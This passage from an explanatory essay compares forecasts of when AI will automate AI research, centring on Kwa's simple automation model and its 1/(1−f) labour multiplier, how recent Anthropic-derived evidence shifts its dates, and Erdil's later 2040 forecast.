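These six tests are not independent. The first two share a model. Staff reports determine the last row and one of the two dates in the third row. The data on uplift, automation and the recent acceleration come largely from Anthropic, so if its recent progress is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several rows will be wrong in the same direction. Davidson's toy model depends less on Anthropic's data, but it assumes the feedback whose strength is in dispute. Mowshowitz reports that Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's automation graph and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, but that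 is a second reading of the same graph.

Several of the methods leave out further speedup from automation, which makes their dates too late if the feedback is strong. Self-reports may make the dates too early. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

The February date also shows how much a single observation can change the forecast. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that had a speedup of 1.2x in May as well as 1.7x in November, the model's dates moved later, because most runs that reach 1.7x by November are growing faster than those two points imply.

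### Later dates

Kwa had built his simpler model in February 2026, before any of this evidence. It has eight parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, and makes no use of time horizons, which he considers too poorly defined to settle whether doublings get easier. The share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, *f*, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, so AI multiplies their labour by:

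1 / (1 − f)

Labour doubles at 50% automation and grows a hundredfold at 99%. Kwa's median estimate is that automation reaches 99% in 2032. His assumptions are deliberately cautious: automation never reaches 100%, AI's strength at one task can't make up for its weakness at another, and growth doesn't become superexponential unless its inputs do.

Kwa calls the parameters "basically educated guesses". He assumed that raising *f* from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 steps of that size, or between a thousand and 240 million times more effective compute. At the model's starting rates, effective compute grows about 13x a year (5x from algorithms and 2.6x from compute), so going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

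Part of the gap between 2032 and 2027 comes from the date of the evidence. Kwa put *f* at 25% to 50% in January 2026, which implies at most a doubling of labour. If Cotra's tenfold speedup is right, *f* at Anthropic is already about 90%. With a step size near the middle of Kwa's range and growth still at 13x a year, 99% automation would then arrive around mid-2029. Kwa's cautious model therefore gives a much earlier date with the November evidence, though still later than the AI Futures Project's.

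Kwa thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. Progress might stall, for example, if growth in compute and human labour slowed around 2030 and nobody found a new architecture or a new way to turn resources into performance. He could not test the model against the past, because AI systems did very little AI research before 2025.

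Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is later still, at 2040. He gave it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Erdil therefore takes a fast takeoff seriously, and disagrees with the AI Futures Project mainly about how likely it is. In Kwa's model, a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research, or else a barrier that stalls progress. Limits on capital and chip supply could plausibly slow compute growth before 2030, so such a barrier is not far-fetched. Automating all work may also take longer than automating AI research, since much other work is harder to check and needs more than software.
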